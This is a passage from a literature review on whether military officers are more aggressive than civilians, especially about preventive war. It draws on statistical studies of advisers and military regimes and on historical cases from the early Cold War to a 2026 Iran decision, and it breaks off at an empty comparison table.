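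Hawkishness scores predicted advice fairly well. In a sample of 425 meetings, people at the 80th percentile were 72 percent more likely to recommend force or confrontation than people at the 20th. The scores also predicted conflictual decisions, which include threats and military moves against adversaries as well as attacks. When advisers were weighted by how much they spoke, the expected number of these decisions per meeting tripled, from 0.14 with the most dovish set of advisers to 0.42 with the most hawkish. The president's own score made no clear difference, although eight presidents are too few to settle that.

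Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs generally score higher than secretaries of state. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chairman's score reflects how survey respondents with similar backgrounds answered, not what he told a president. In the study's worked example from 1954, Admiral Radford scores 0.72. General Ridgway, also a serving officer with wartime experience and almost the same age, would probably have received a similar score. Yet Radford wanted to bomb the Vietminh that spring, and Ridgway firmly opposed it.

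The article does not directly compare what officers and civilians recommended. Its closest measure is the number of people from each agency at a meeting, which the researchers included as a control. The table shows how decisions differed when a meeting had one more person from an agency and one fewer from elsewhere in the government, with the advisers' hawkishness held constant.

| One more attendee from | Conflictual decisions | Conflictual minus cooperative decisions, per meeting |
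|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | 38% more | +0.14 |
| Defense Department | 14% more | +0.05 |
| State Department | No clear change | No clear change |
| The military | No clear change | +0.07 |

Having more officers in the room was not clearly associated with more hostile decisions, but the balance of decisions did shift away from cooperation. Intelligence officials, whom theories of military bias seldom mention, had the strongest association with hostile decisions. These associations don't prove that the attendees caused the decisions. A president already considering force may invite more officers, and Jost and colleagues controlled for the meeting's agenda, which only partly addresses this problem. The hawkishness score also takes account of whether someone was an officer, so the table shows only the association that remains after that.

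### Whether to fight and how to fight

Kimminau's dissertation, *Civil-Military Relations and Strategy* (2001), uses content analysis to compare American strategy texts by officers and civilians from 1995 to 2000. Kimminau was a serving Air Force officer when he wrote it. He found that the officers' texts were more offensive overall, but the difference was large only in doctrine. On national missile defense, the civilians' texts were more offensive.

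Kimminau found that support for offense depended more on the question than on the author's profession. Civilians favored offense more than officers did when the question was whether to act, and officers favored it more when the question was how to act. Betts found much the same in his Cold War cases, using a different method. Kimminau's result supports Posen's claim about doctrine, but it counts against the idea that officers are more eager than civilians to start wars.

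Kimminau also found that defense civilians fell between officers and other civilians. If so, Schub's comparison of State and Defense civilians probably understates the difference between officers and diplomats, whatever its direction.

The two studies' findings on uncertainty conflict. Schub's Defense officials sounded most certain on military topics, whereas in Kimminau's texts officers expressed more uncertainty than civilians about doctrine, their own specialty. Kimminau suggests that people admit more doubt about subjects they feel competent in or responsible for. The setting may also matter, since an officer writing doctrine has to allow for unforeseeable wars, while an officer briefing a president in a crisis has a particular enemy to describe and little time.

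### What officers say in surveys

Researchers can survey officers directly about the use of force, but they often compare them with the general public, which does not advise presidents. For *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?*, Zwald and Berejikian surveyed 470 active-duty American officers and a representative sample of the public. They asked about the proper role of military force, the causes and costs of future wars, and the direction of national security over the next decade. The answers partly confirmed Huntington's contrast between a liberal society and a conservative military mind, but the two groups also differed in important ways he did not predict.

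The question about the next decade comes closest to measuring the motive for preventive war, but a gap between officers' answers and the public's would not show whether officers are more pessimistic than the civilians who meet with them in the White House.

Canadian officers seem politically close to other Canadians. In *Officers and Civilians*, Garnett, Leuprecht and Caal-Lam (2025) compared survey responses from 809 former students of Canada's military colleges with those of civilians who also had post-secondary education. On a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), the former students averaged 5.44 and the civilians 4.90. Controlling for age, gender and other characteristics reduced the difference to 0.31 points. The survey did not ask about the use of force, and a small difference in political orientation is a poor guide to whether someone would recommend a war.

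### Selection, training and the job itself

If officers do think differently from civilians, they may have done so before they joined (selection), or military life may have changed their views (socialization). In the Canadian survey, the graduates were slightly less interested in politics than the civilians once gender and other characteristics were controlled for. Without those controls, the graduates appeared more interested, but only 9 percent of them were women, compared with 55 percent of the civilians, and women in both groups reported less interest than men.

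Studies of cadets suggest that officers' views reflect both the beliefs they held before training and what happened afterward. For *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed cadets in 12 Army training battalions at American universities. Democratic-leaning cadets generally gave more weight to protecting civilians in war than Republican-leaning ones did, and this difference partly survived their training. Inkstick's *How to Train Your Dragon Part I* describes another survey by Bell, in which cadets at West Point and at universities held fairly similar views as freshmen, so differences among older cadets could have arisen afterward.

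However, comparing freshmen with seniors can overstate the effect of training, because cadets who dislike what they are taught may leave before their senior year. Garnett and colleagues point out that a sample of graduates leaves out people who rejected the outlook the colleges promote.

The organizational view depends on a third possibility, that the job itself gives officers a reason to argue for certain policies. That reason should weaken when they retire or move to a civilian post, while the effects of selection and socialization should last longer. A survey taken at one point in an officer's career cannot distinguish among these three explanations.

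### From a questionnaire to a crisis

An officer's general attitude to force may be a poor guide to what he tells a president. He may favor a strong response in principle but know that his ammunition is low or that his best units are overseas. Advisers also consider how people at home will react to a decision. In a survey experiment on American officers, Lin-Greenberg (2022), *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, found that public opposition made them less likely to recommend force.

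Few survey respondents will ever advise a president, and those who do will first have gone through decades of promotion and then a political appointment. Presidents can pass over generals whose views they dislike. Senior officers can also influence a decision through their troop estimates, and survey questions about the proper role of force do not measure that influence.

Public speeches are not much better evidence. *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025) examines how military experience relates to what American elites said about casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. But veterans are a poor stand-in for serving officers (Gelpi and Feaver's study has the same problem), and those in politics usually speak to voters as well as the president.

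Still, Jost and colleagues' survey-based scores predict what people recommended in private meetings. Attitudes evidently affect advice on average, even if they often fail to predict what a particular general will say.

### What would settle it

A decisive study would compare the advice officers and civilians gave in the same meetings, before the president had made up his mind. The people judging how aggressive each proposal was should not know who made it. They would also need to separate advice on whether to fight from advice on when and how, since Betts and Kimminau both found that whether officers and civilians differ depends on the type of advice.

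Detecting a difference between officers' and civilians' advice would take a large study. If officers took the more aggressive side in 60 percent of their disagreements with civilians, a study would need about 190 disagreements to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance. Schub's 61 crises produced only about 33. The United States has not had enough crises to supply 190, so researchers would have to add other countries or compare individual statements. Jost and colleagues have already coded 18,836 statements, nearly all by speakers they could identify, for whether each one called for force or conflict. Comparing the officers with the civilians in that data would take little new work, although the Pentagon may release its records more slowly than the State Department does.

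Researchers could follow people who changed posts to separate the effect of the job from selection and socialization. George Marshall, for example, was Army chief of staff and later ran the State and Defense departments, and Colin Powell was chairman of the Joint Chiefs before he became secretary of state. There are too few such people for statistical analysis, but researchers could compare the advice they gave in each post to see whether their views changed with the job.

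For preventive war, the most useful evidence would be advisers' estimates of the odds of winning now, the odds of winning later, and the chance that the later war would happen. Officers may well recommend the same policies as civilians and still give a president more pessimistic forecasts. A count of who proposed force would miss this difference, even if the forecasts persuaded him to attack.

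## Do governments run by officers start more conflicts?

Most of the evidence that officers are cautious comes from the United States, where a president can fire a general whose war goes badly. American officers may hold back because they know what war is like, or only because civilians can punish them for failure. Political scientists have tried to tell these explanations apart by studying countries where officers run the government.

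### Caution without civilian oversight

Todd Sechser's *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* was the first statistical test of the two explanations. If experience makes soldiers cautious, military governments should start fewer conflicts than civilian ones. But if soldiers are cautious because they fear punishment, their caution should fade once nobody can punish them. Sechser found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts, and that states with strong civilian control were less likely to.

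He infers that militaries without civilian oversight may not share the caution that American officers often show. If he is right, Posen and Betts could be describing the same officers, who have an interest in using force but advise against it when a defeat would end their careers. But his inference goes further than the finding, because juntas may start more conflicts for reasons unrelated to what officers want, and American officers might stay cautious without supervision even if junta officers are aggressive.

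Comparing military governments with civilian ones can confuse the effect of military rule with the effect of dictatorship, so later researchers compared military dictators with civilian ones. Lai and Slater (2006), Debs and Goemans (2010) and Weeks (2012) all found military dictatorships more prone to conflict than at least some civilian ones, though they disagreed about why.

### Do threats produce both juntas and disputes?

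Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, argues that territorial disputes could instead explain these results, because they make a country more likely both to come under military rule and to start conflicts. A country in a territorial dispute with a neighbor needs a large army, and a large, united and well-funded army is in a good position to seize power. Its rulers could reduce the risk of a coup by promoting loyal officers over able ones, but the army would then fight badly against the neighbor. Countries also use force more often over territory than over other issues.

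Kim found that a new junta was two to three times as likely to emerge in a country with a territorial rival as in one with no rival, depending on how he measured rivalry. He found no similar pattern for other kinds of dictatorship or for rivalries over other issues.

He then studied which states started militarized disputes (threats, displays or uses of force against another state) from 1946 to 2000. He looked at each pair of countries in each year, which gave him almost 850,000 observations. The table converts some of his results into the odds of starting a dispute, with a democracy's odds set at 1.

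| Type of government | No control for rivals | Controlling for territorial rivals | Also allowing for lasting differences between pairs of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Military strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Party-led civilian dictatorship | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Civilian strongman | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

In the first column, juntas start more disputes than party-led dictatorships do, as earlier researchers had found. The gap narrows and is no longer statistically significant when Kim controls for territorial rivals. In the last column, party-led dictatorships have slightly higher odds of starting a dispute than juntas, though that difference isn't significant either. Civilian strongmen have the highest odds in every column.

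Kim slightly overstates his result when he writes that the link between military rule and conflict disappears once he controls for territorial threats. That control alone removes only about two-fifths of the gap between juntas and party-led dictatorships. The gap disappears, even without that control, when he accounts for some pairs of countries always being more prone to conflict than others.

Controlling for rivalry may also hide some of the effect Kim is trying to measure. His criteria for a rivalry include at least three militarized disputes over the same issues. A belligerent junta could create such a rivalry itself, and controlling for it would then understate the junta's effect on conflict. Kim accepts that military rulers may start rivalries on purpose and leaves the question to future research.

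He answers this better with a test that compares each pair of countries only with itself over time. If officers are more aggressive, Argentina should start more disputes under a military dictatorship than under a civilian one. The results were similar to those in the last column, with no sign that military rule made countries more aggressive. This is the best evidence against the idea that juntas are unusually aggressive, because a country's geography and old enemies stay the same when its government changes.

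Kim also found that juntas started more disputes than party-led dictatorships only when territory was at stake. He takes this as further evidence that the neighborhood explains the difference, since a generally aggressive government should start more disputes over other issues too. But officers might care more about borders than about other issues because defending territory is their job. The American veterans Feaver and Gelpi studied also preferred traditional missions of that kind.

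### How soon military rulers start disputes

General Leopoldo Galtieri became head of Argentina's junta in December 1981, and less than four months later Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory. In *Trigger-happy?*, Siverson and Johnson (2016) asked whether leaders of military governments typically start conflicts so soon after taking office. They took leaders who entered office between 1946 and 1999 and counted the days until each started a militarized dispute. Of these leaders, 509 started at least one dispute, and 329 started at least one that involved force.

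The three earlier studies often disagreed about who counted as a military ruler. Weeks listed 105 junta leaders and Lai and Slater listed 50, but only 16 people were on both lists. Siverson and Johnson therefore used two definitions. The loose one covered the 314 leaders whom at least one study classed as military, and the strict one covered the 104 whom all three did.

At any given point in office, military rulers under the strict definition were 2.3 times as likely as other leaders to start their first dispute involving force. Under the loose definition, they were 1.9 times as likely. The strictly defined group was no quicker than other leaders to start disputes that stopped short of force.

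That last result helps answer the common objection that most militarized disputes are too minor to be good evidence about war. If officers' governments were merely more careless about border patrols, the difference should have appeared in minor disputes too. Kim also repeated his tests using only disputes that involved force, and then using international crises, which exclude unauthorized clashes. He still did not find military rulers more belligerent than others, so minor incidents do not explain why his results differ from Siverson and Johnson's.

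In *Trigger-happy?*, Siverson and Johnson found that military rulers are more likely than other leaders to start a first violent dispute at any time in their rule. Their method can't show that military rulers rush into conflict soon after taking power, as the title suggests, because they assume that the ratio between the two groups' risks is the same in a ruler's first month as in his fifth year. Their finding is therefore much closer to what Kim measured than the title implies.

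They also tried to account for dangerous surroundings by controlling for region, borders, alliances and rivalry, which lowered the ratio to about 1.8 for the weakest states. But their rivalry control records only whether a leader's first dispute was with a rival. A leader who never started a dispute counts as having no rival, even if there is a hostile army across the border. Kim's measures count a rivalry whether or not the current leader acts on it, so his study better addresses the objection that officers take power where threats are already high.

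The two studies also disagree about civilian strongmen. They start the most disputes in Kim's data, but Siverson and Johnson found them no quicker than other leaders to start a violent dispute. The researchers classified governments differently, which may explain much of the disagreement.

### Soldiers who are also dictators

A general who governs has to worry about coups, protests and the economy, so his decisions may reveal little about what he would advise as a soldier. The three earlier studies give different accounts of why military rulers fight:

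- Lai and Slater argue that juntas lack a ruling party to keep the public and the elite loyal, so they use foreign conflict to win support.
- Debs and Goemans argue that military dictators are more likely than civilian ones to face prison or death after losing power, which makes them less willing to offer concessions that could settle a dispute peacefully.
- Weeks argues that military training leads officers to see the world as threatening and force as effective.

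Only Weeks's explanation is about officers' own preferences. Siverson and Johnson think conflicts that start soon after a military ruler takes power fit this explanation best, because a new ruler has little immediate need for a diversion and good reason to secure his position first. But a new ruler may have inherited a dispute that was already close to violence, perhaps one that helped bring the army to power.

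Leaders' biographies test Weeks's idea more directly. Kim cites Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam, who studied more than 2,500 leaders from 1875 to 2004. They found that leaders who had served in the military but never seen combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts. This is consistent with the old argument that combat makes soldiers careful, but it suggests that military service without combat does not.

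Limits on the ruler's power may matter more than whether he is an officer. Mukhametov, in *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, examined who started 38 wars between 1946 and 2007, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Military strongmen started more of them than juntas did. He attributes this to junta members being able to block their chairman. He also found that the wars military rulers started coincided with existing territorial disputes, as Kim would expect.

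Mukhametov rejects the idea that military governments are the most warlike dictatorships because, in one classification, they started 26 percent of the wars and civilian dictatorships started 36 percent. But these shares depend partly on how common each type of government was. In a similar classification that Siverson and Johnson used, military dictators were 15 percent of leaders and civilian dictators were 20 percent. Each group's share of wars started was therefore somewhat under twice its share of leaders. The comparison is rough, and military rulers tend to have short tenures, so they may start more wars per year in office. Still, it gives little support to the view that officers are much more warlike than other dictators.

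### When officers and civilians share power

Many governments are neither juntas nor fully civilian. White (2021), in *Generals in the Cabinet*, counted the posts that officers held in cabinets and state councils around the world and compared three predictions. The first is that officers are aggressive, so their presence leads to more conflict, and the second is that they are cautious, so it leads to less. The third is that conflict becomes more likely when officers and civilians share political power, because their competition makes the government worse at discussing and deciding security questions.

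White found most support for the third. This changes how to interpret Sechser's result, since officers in government could make conflict more likely without being more hawkish than their civilian colleagues. Ministers and generals who compete for influence may hide information from each other. On this view, it is more useful to ask whether the two sides can assess a war honestly together than which side is keener to fight.

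White's earlier dissertation, *Crises and Crisis Generations* (2016), complicates Kim's argument about threats. White used data on officers in national governing bodies from 1964 to 2008 and found that major international crises led militaries to withdraw from government, first soon after the crisis and again years later, when officers who had been junior during the crisis became generals. Both scholars could be right, because Kim studied lasting rivalries and White studied sudden crises. But if officers leave office after a crisis, the tense years that follow may count as civilian rule, which would make civilians look more conflict-prone than they are.

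*Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, starts from the problem that cross-national studies have produced mixed findings and done little to clarify this debate. Its title refers to variety in the force states use abroad, and the earlier studies did measure different things. For example, Lai and Slater counted disputes that a state started, while Debs and Goemans counted wars it took part in, whoever started them. The same officers could favor a border raid and oppose a peacekeeping mission, so a study that counts them together might find no effect.

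### From juntas to the United States and China

The military governments in these studies mostly ran weak states. The later studies also cover only the years after the Second World War, so they leave out imperial Germany and imperial Japan, Van Evera's two full cases of militarism. Kim controls for military strength and great-power status, but controls cannot make up for the shortage of great powers under military rule. Siverson and Johnson looked at strength more closely and found that, with their other controls in place, the gap between military and other leaders closed among stronger states, though they had few powerful juntas to judge from.

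Neither the United States nor China has a military government, so the finding that juntas start more disputes does not show that either country's officers will push for war. At most, Sechser's result suggests that American officers might become less cautious if civilian oversight weakened. His study can't show how much oversight would have to weaken before that happened.

For China, the results on strongmen may matter more than those on juntas. In Kim's data, party-led dictatorships like China start far fewer disputes than civilian strongmen do. But if nobody in the party can now restrain Xi Jinping, China resembles Kim's most dispute-prone type, even though Xi is a civilian with firm control over the army.

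Officers can still have a say under firm political control. White describes how the Chinese military withdrew from governing bodies in the 1980s, when officers who had served as juniors in the Korean War were reaching senior posts. He expects such officers to leave civilian politics alone but to insist on being heard about security. They would therefore expect to be consulted about a war to stop a rival's rise.

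These datasets can't show whether officers favor preventive war, because they don't record why a state acted. Kim tried two ways of identifying who started a dispute. One picks the state that made the first military move, but that state might have been preempting an attack. The other picks the state that wanted to change the existing situation by force, but a declining power may fight to keep things as they are. Researchers could code motives, but they would have few cases to compare. Mukhametov lists only about six to ten wars started by military governments, depending on the classification.

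Sechser's reasoning suggests how oversight could affect advice on preventive war. The president can fire a general within weeks for recommending an attack that fails, but a general who recommends waiting will probably have retired if the rival pulls ahead ten years later. An officer who cares about his career therefore has a reason to advise waiting, unless the president already wants to attack and is more likely to fire him for objecting.

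## What officers advised when preventive war was proposed

Career-minded officers may have good reason to advise waiting, but in the early Cold War several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. One of them lost his post for saying so to the press. Records of debates over preventive war are the most direct evidence on whether officers favor it in particular.

Scott Sagan's chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with Kenneth Waltz, is the main statement of the view that military officers favor preventive war more than civilians do. Sagan accepts that officers may be no keener than civilians on military intervention in general, as Betts found, but he thinks preventive war is the exception.

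### Sagan's five reasons

Waltz argues that a sensible government will not attack a rival's nuclear program. The rival could rebuild, so the attacker would have to strike again and again or occupy the country. Once the rival might have even a few bombs, the risk of retaliation is too great. Sagan replies that governments rely on military organizations whose members see the problem differently, for five reasons:

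- Officers tend to think that war is likely and, in the long run, inevitable. This is partly because of who joins and partly because of what the career teaches them.
- They aim at defeating the enemy's forces, and give less weight to the diplomatic, moral and domestic costs of doing so.
- They prefer decisive offensives, for much the same reasons that Posen gives.
- They plan one stage at a time, so they work on the coming war and put off thinking about what follows victory.
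- They regard the postwar world as the politicians' job.

The elder Moltke's advice in 1875 fits most of this list. According to Silverstone, he calculated that Germany would lose another 100,000 soldiers if it fought France later, and he left it to Bismarck to consider how the rest of Europe would react.

The last four reasons should make officers keener on any big war, preventive or not. The first matters most for preventive war, and Huntington's pessimistic officer is already inclined to believe it. The other four may explain why he dislikes small interventions. Those are usually limited wars that politicians supervise closely, while a preventive war against a major rival would be the decisive kind he has trained for.

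### American officers and the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1950

Within weeks of Japan's surrender, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called for readiness to act abroad "to anticipate and prevent attack" and warned against letting an enemy strike first, in a top-secret paper of September 1945 on postwar policy. Sagan counts this as advocacy of preventive war. But the chiefs were writing about a time when hostile forces were visibly gathering, so they could equally have been describing a preemptive attack.

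*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) traces the idea of preventive war to the theory of strategic bombing. Airmen believed that no defense could stop every bomber, so it was safest to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories before he used them. In 1947 a board reviewing the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that the United States should revise its traditional definition of aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to President Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets. They noted that the decision was political and his to make, but did not argue against the change.

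Civilians were involved at each step. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the board. Defense Secretary James Forrestal added a letter pointing out a proposed law that would require the president, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

In April 1950 NSC-68, a long government review of policy toward the Soviet Union, gave three objections to preventive war. An atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Many Americans would find the attack repugnant. So would the allies, which would make it hard to build a decent international order afterward. NSC-68 did allow the United States to strike if a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to start, so it ruled out preventive war but not preemption.

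Officers had helped supply the first objection. In 1949 the chiefs' own Harmon Report estimated that atomic strikes on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry but might unite its people and strengthen their will to fight. Some generals were more optimistic than this assessment.

Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, favored preventive war. After World War II he wrote that an enemy who builds a force meant for America's eventual destruction has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force is self-defense. By that definition, nearly any arms program would justify an attack. In September 1950 he recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post. Sagan says Truman fired him, while Gentile says the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, did. If it was Vandenberg, he punished Anderson for a view he partly shared,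 since Sagan lists him with Curtis LeMay, Nathan Twining and three other generals who privately sympathized with preventive war.

Just before Anderson's interview, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, a civilian, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell also favored preventive war at the time. Sagan knows this, and claims only that officers were the most numerous and persistent supporters of preventive war inside the government.

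He also points out that this enthusiasm did not extend to every use of the bomb. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers recommended against using atomic weapons there.

### Eisenhower's generals

The argument returned in 1953, as the Soviet Union was building a larger arsenal and working on thermonuclear weapons. In August General Twining, by then Air Force chief of staff, sent the Joint Chiefs a memorandum on "The Coming National Crisis". He divided the future into a period when the United States could still survive a Soviet attack and one when it could not. If the United States had not achieved its aims by the end of the first period, he wrote, it must either be ready for decisions that might involve general war or leave its survival to the whims of "proven barbarians". This is an almost pure closing-window argument. Twining described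 the alternative to an attack as suicide, though he did not quite recommend attacking.

The Air War College went into more detail in Project Control, a study it conducted in 1953 and 1954. The study proposed that the United States take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless the Soviet Union withdrew from Eastern Europe, ended its alliance with China and dissolved the Cominform, its organization of foreign communist parties. Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, welcomed the plan when he heard it in July 1954. State Department officials called it another version of preventive war, and it is hard to see how Soviet leaders could have accepted its terms.

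In mid-1954 Eisenhower also heard about a report by the chiefs' Advance Study Group. According to a memorandum from the time, the report plainly favored provoking a war soon, before Soviet thermonuclear weapons could threaten the American mainland. General Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, condemned the idea as contrary to the country's founding principles, the historian David Rosenberg found.

The chiefs saw little hope in negotiation. In a memorandum to the defense secretary that June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) recalled their view that any disarmament agreement with the Soviet Union would seriously harm American security. Officers who rule out diplomacy have fewer reasons to delay a war. In November Radford told the National Security Council that current policy would lead to a showdown by 1959 or 1960, and that the chiefs could guarantee a good outcome only before the Soviet Union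 reached "atomic plenty". He acknowledged that official policy prohibited preventive war.

Eisenhower refused, although he had no moral objection in principle. He doubted that war was inevitable, because he thought American weapons would deter the Soviet Union and that its system might eventually collapse from within. He also asked what a victory would be worth. In June 1954 he told a group of officers to imagine that they had destroyed every important Soviet city in a day. They would then be responsible, he said, for a ruined and starving territory without a government, stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Bismarck had asked the same question about victory on a smaller scale, and Sagan says officers leave such matters to others. Two months later, as *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War* (1954) reported, Eisenhower publicly dismissed the idea of preventive war as ridiculous.

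Eisenhower had not always been so sure that preventive war was wrong. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the country might one day have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that officials throughout the government, including civilians, worried about the fading nuclear lead in these years. This weakens the contrast between eager generals and skeptical politicians, but generals still kept arguing for preventive war after two presidents had rejected it. Sagan thinks the military's logic might have prevailed without the two presidents' broader moral and political objections, though he does not claim that the United States almost launched such a war.

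### Who wanted to attack China's nuclear program?

Sagan sees the same division in the early 1960s, when China was building its first bomb. In his account, State Department officials expected a nuclear China to remain weak and cautious. The Joint Chiefs said a conventional strike on China's nuclear sites was feasible and also recommended considering the use of nuclear weapons. Civilian leaders rejected the military's position because the Soviet Union would not cooperate and might retaliate.

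In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) found from archival records that much of the pressure for action against China's nuclear program came from President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. In January 1963 Bundy told the director of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act. The head of the arms control agency later recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese facilities. In July Kennedy instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

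The chiefs were more careful at first. In February 1963 Paul Nitze, a civilian in the Pentagon, asked them how the United States might get China to sign a nuclear test ban. They replied in April with a list of options that ran from propaganda and blockade to air raids and a single tactical nuclear weapon. In the covering memorandum, which General LeMay signed as acting chairman, they called overt force "unrealistic" and warned of retaliation, escalation and the difficulty of justifying an attack to the world.

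The memorandum is weaker evidence than LeMay's surprising signature makes it seem. He was explaining that force could not make China keep a treaty it had signed under duress, which is a separate question from whether bombers could set back its nuclear program. He also thought that Soviet cooperation would make an attack much safer.

According to this account, the chiefs drew up their strike plan because a Pentagon civilian, McGeorge Bundy's brother William, asked for one on July 31, 1963. They finished it in December. The conventional attack needed a great many sorties, which is probably why they suggested considering a nuclear one. That suggestion was alarming, but Sagan's summary makes it sound as if the military was campaigning for an attack, when the chiefs were responding to a request from civilians.

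Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the fullest case against attacking China's nuclear program. He argued in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China could not reach the United States and would want the bomb mainly to deter an attack on itself. In April 1964 he added that an air raid might miss undiscovered facilities, would delay the program by only four or five years, and might provoke China to retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. McGeorge Bundy complained that a summary of Johnson's thinking made the problem sound too harmless.

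Johnson was right to distrust the target list. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would produce the plutonium. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Johnson himself thought China might never complete.

On September 15, 1964, Bundy met the secretaries of state and defense and the director of the CIA. They decided to let China test its bomb rather than attack without provocation, unless the United States and China were already fighting or the Soviet Union would join the attack. President Lyndon Johnson, who was running for election on a peace platform, approved this the same day. China tested its bomb a month later.

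Bundy later described the discussions as talk without serious intent, and the historian Lawrence Freedman also doubts that Kennedy was really pressing for a strike. The documents show serious planning, but they cannot show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had agreed. Whatever Kennedy intended, civilians were divided. The State Department's planners were skeptical, but the White House and several civilians in the Pentagon were not.

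Civilians continued to raise such ideas after the test. In 1965 Nitze, who had become secretary of the Navy, joined naval officials in proposing to sink China's first missile-launching submarine on its maiden voyage. They thought China was a few years from having a working one, but China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

### The Soviet Union in 1969 and Pakistan in the 1960s

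Five years after the test, the Soviet Union considered attacking the same Chinese program. Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, and the Soviet air force went on alert and practiced bombing targets built to resemble Chinese nuclear facilities. In Sagan's account, the political leadership did not approve an attack, partly because the United States put its nuclear forces on alert. Burr and Richelson do not settle whether Moscow meant to carry out its threats.

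The best-known inside account is a memoir by Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, though a defector's memoir is weak evidence. He wrote that the defense minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, wanted to remove the Chinese threat permanently with very large nuclear weapons. According to Shevchenko, another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, disagreed and thought a nuclear attack on China would lead to a world war.

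Pakistan is a harder test of Sagan's argument because soldiers ran its government. In the fall of 1962, senior officers urged President Ayub Khan to attack India while its army was fighting China. Ayub refused, but in 1965 he went to war for Kashmir before India could finish building up its forces. Sagan treats both episodes as examples of military bias, although Ayub, who rejected the 1962 attack, was himself a field marshal.

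The 1965 decision was not purely the army's either. Pakistan's civilian foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, was among the keenest supporters of the plan to send infiltrators into Kashmir. The army's commander, General Muhammad Musa, later claimed to have had serious doubts about it, but he was writing after the war had gone badly and had a strong motive to say so.

### Iraq in 2003

President George W. Bush and his advisers called the invasion of Iraq preemptive. In Levy's terms the invasion was preventive, because they feared the weapons Iraq might have later and had no evidence that Iraq was about to attack. The main advocates of the invasion were civilians, including Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld.

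In the most famous military warning, General Eric Shinseki, the Army chief of staff, told a Senate committee in February 2003 that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, told Congress that this was "wildly off the mark". An officer was worried about the aftermath and a civilian dismissed the concern, which is the reverse of what Sagan's last two reasons predict.

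General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, fits them much better. In his memoirs, he recalled telling officials in Washington to attend to the aftermath while he attended to the war itself. Neither general publicly opposed the invasion.

### General Caine and Iran

In February 2026, while President Trump was considering a large attack on Iran, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine, had reportedly been warning of the risks. *Trump's top general warns of Iran strike risks* (Axios, 2026) cited two sources who said he feared a prolonged conflict and American casualties. *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks* (Kemp and Dunlop, 2026) summarized similar newspaper stories, in which Caine had mentioned a shortage of munitions, a lack of allied support and the danger of using up American air defenses.

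Trump replied that it was "100 percent incorrect" that Caine opposed a war. He wrote that Caine, like everyone else, would prefer to avoid one but thought it would be easily won. This conflicts less with the news stories than Trump suggested, because, as Boot's *Trump Should Take the U.S. Military's Warning on Iran Seriously* (2026) pointed out, they had Caine describing risks without supporting or opposing a strike. One of Axios' sources denied that Caine was skeptical and called him "clear-eyed and realistic".

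Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky, in *Balancing act* (2026), reported that Caine spoke freely inside the Pentagon about the scale and complexity of the operation but was more reserved with the president. One source said he was "pulling punches", which his spokesman denied. Caine had reason to be careful, because he had watched the administration push out other senior officers.

He was not cautious about force in general. Two of Axios' sources said he had been "all-in" on the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That raid was over quickly, but at a long White House meeting on Iran, he could not predict what would follow if the United States overthrew the Iranian government.

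His worry about munitions may have had more to do with China than with Iran. The year before, he had objected that a draft of the National Defense Strategy understated the Chinese threat and the need to prepare for a war in the Pacific. Boot cites 2023 war games in which the United States ran out of some long-range missiles within a week of fighting China over Taiwan.

Civilians disagreed about whether Trump should strike. Senator Lindsey Graham and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted him to, and Graham feared that the opportunity would pass. Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, told him that his position was improving every day, whereas the argument for preventive war is that waiting will make one's position worse. Trump eventually chose war.

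### The cases side by side

Iran and Iraq were weaker states that the United States feared might acquire dangerous weapons, not great powers about to overtake it. They still belong in the comparison because part of the argument for attacking each was that waiting would make the danger worse.

| Case | Favored attacking | Opposed or warned | Main grounds for caution | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
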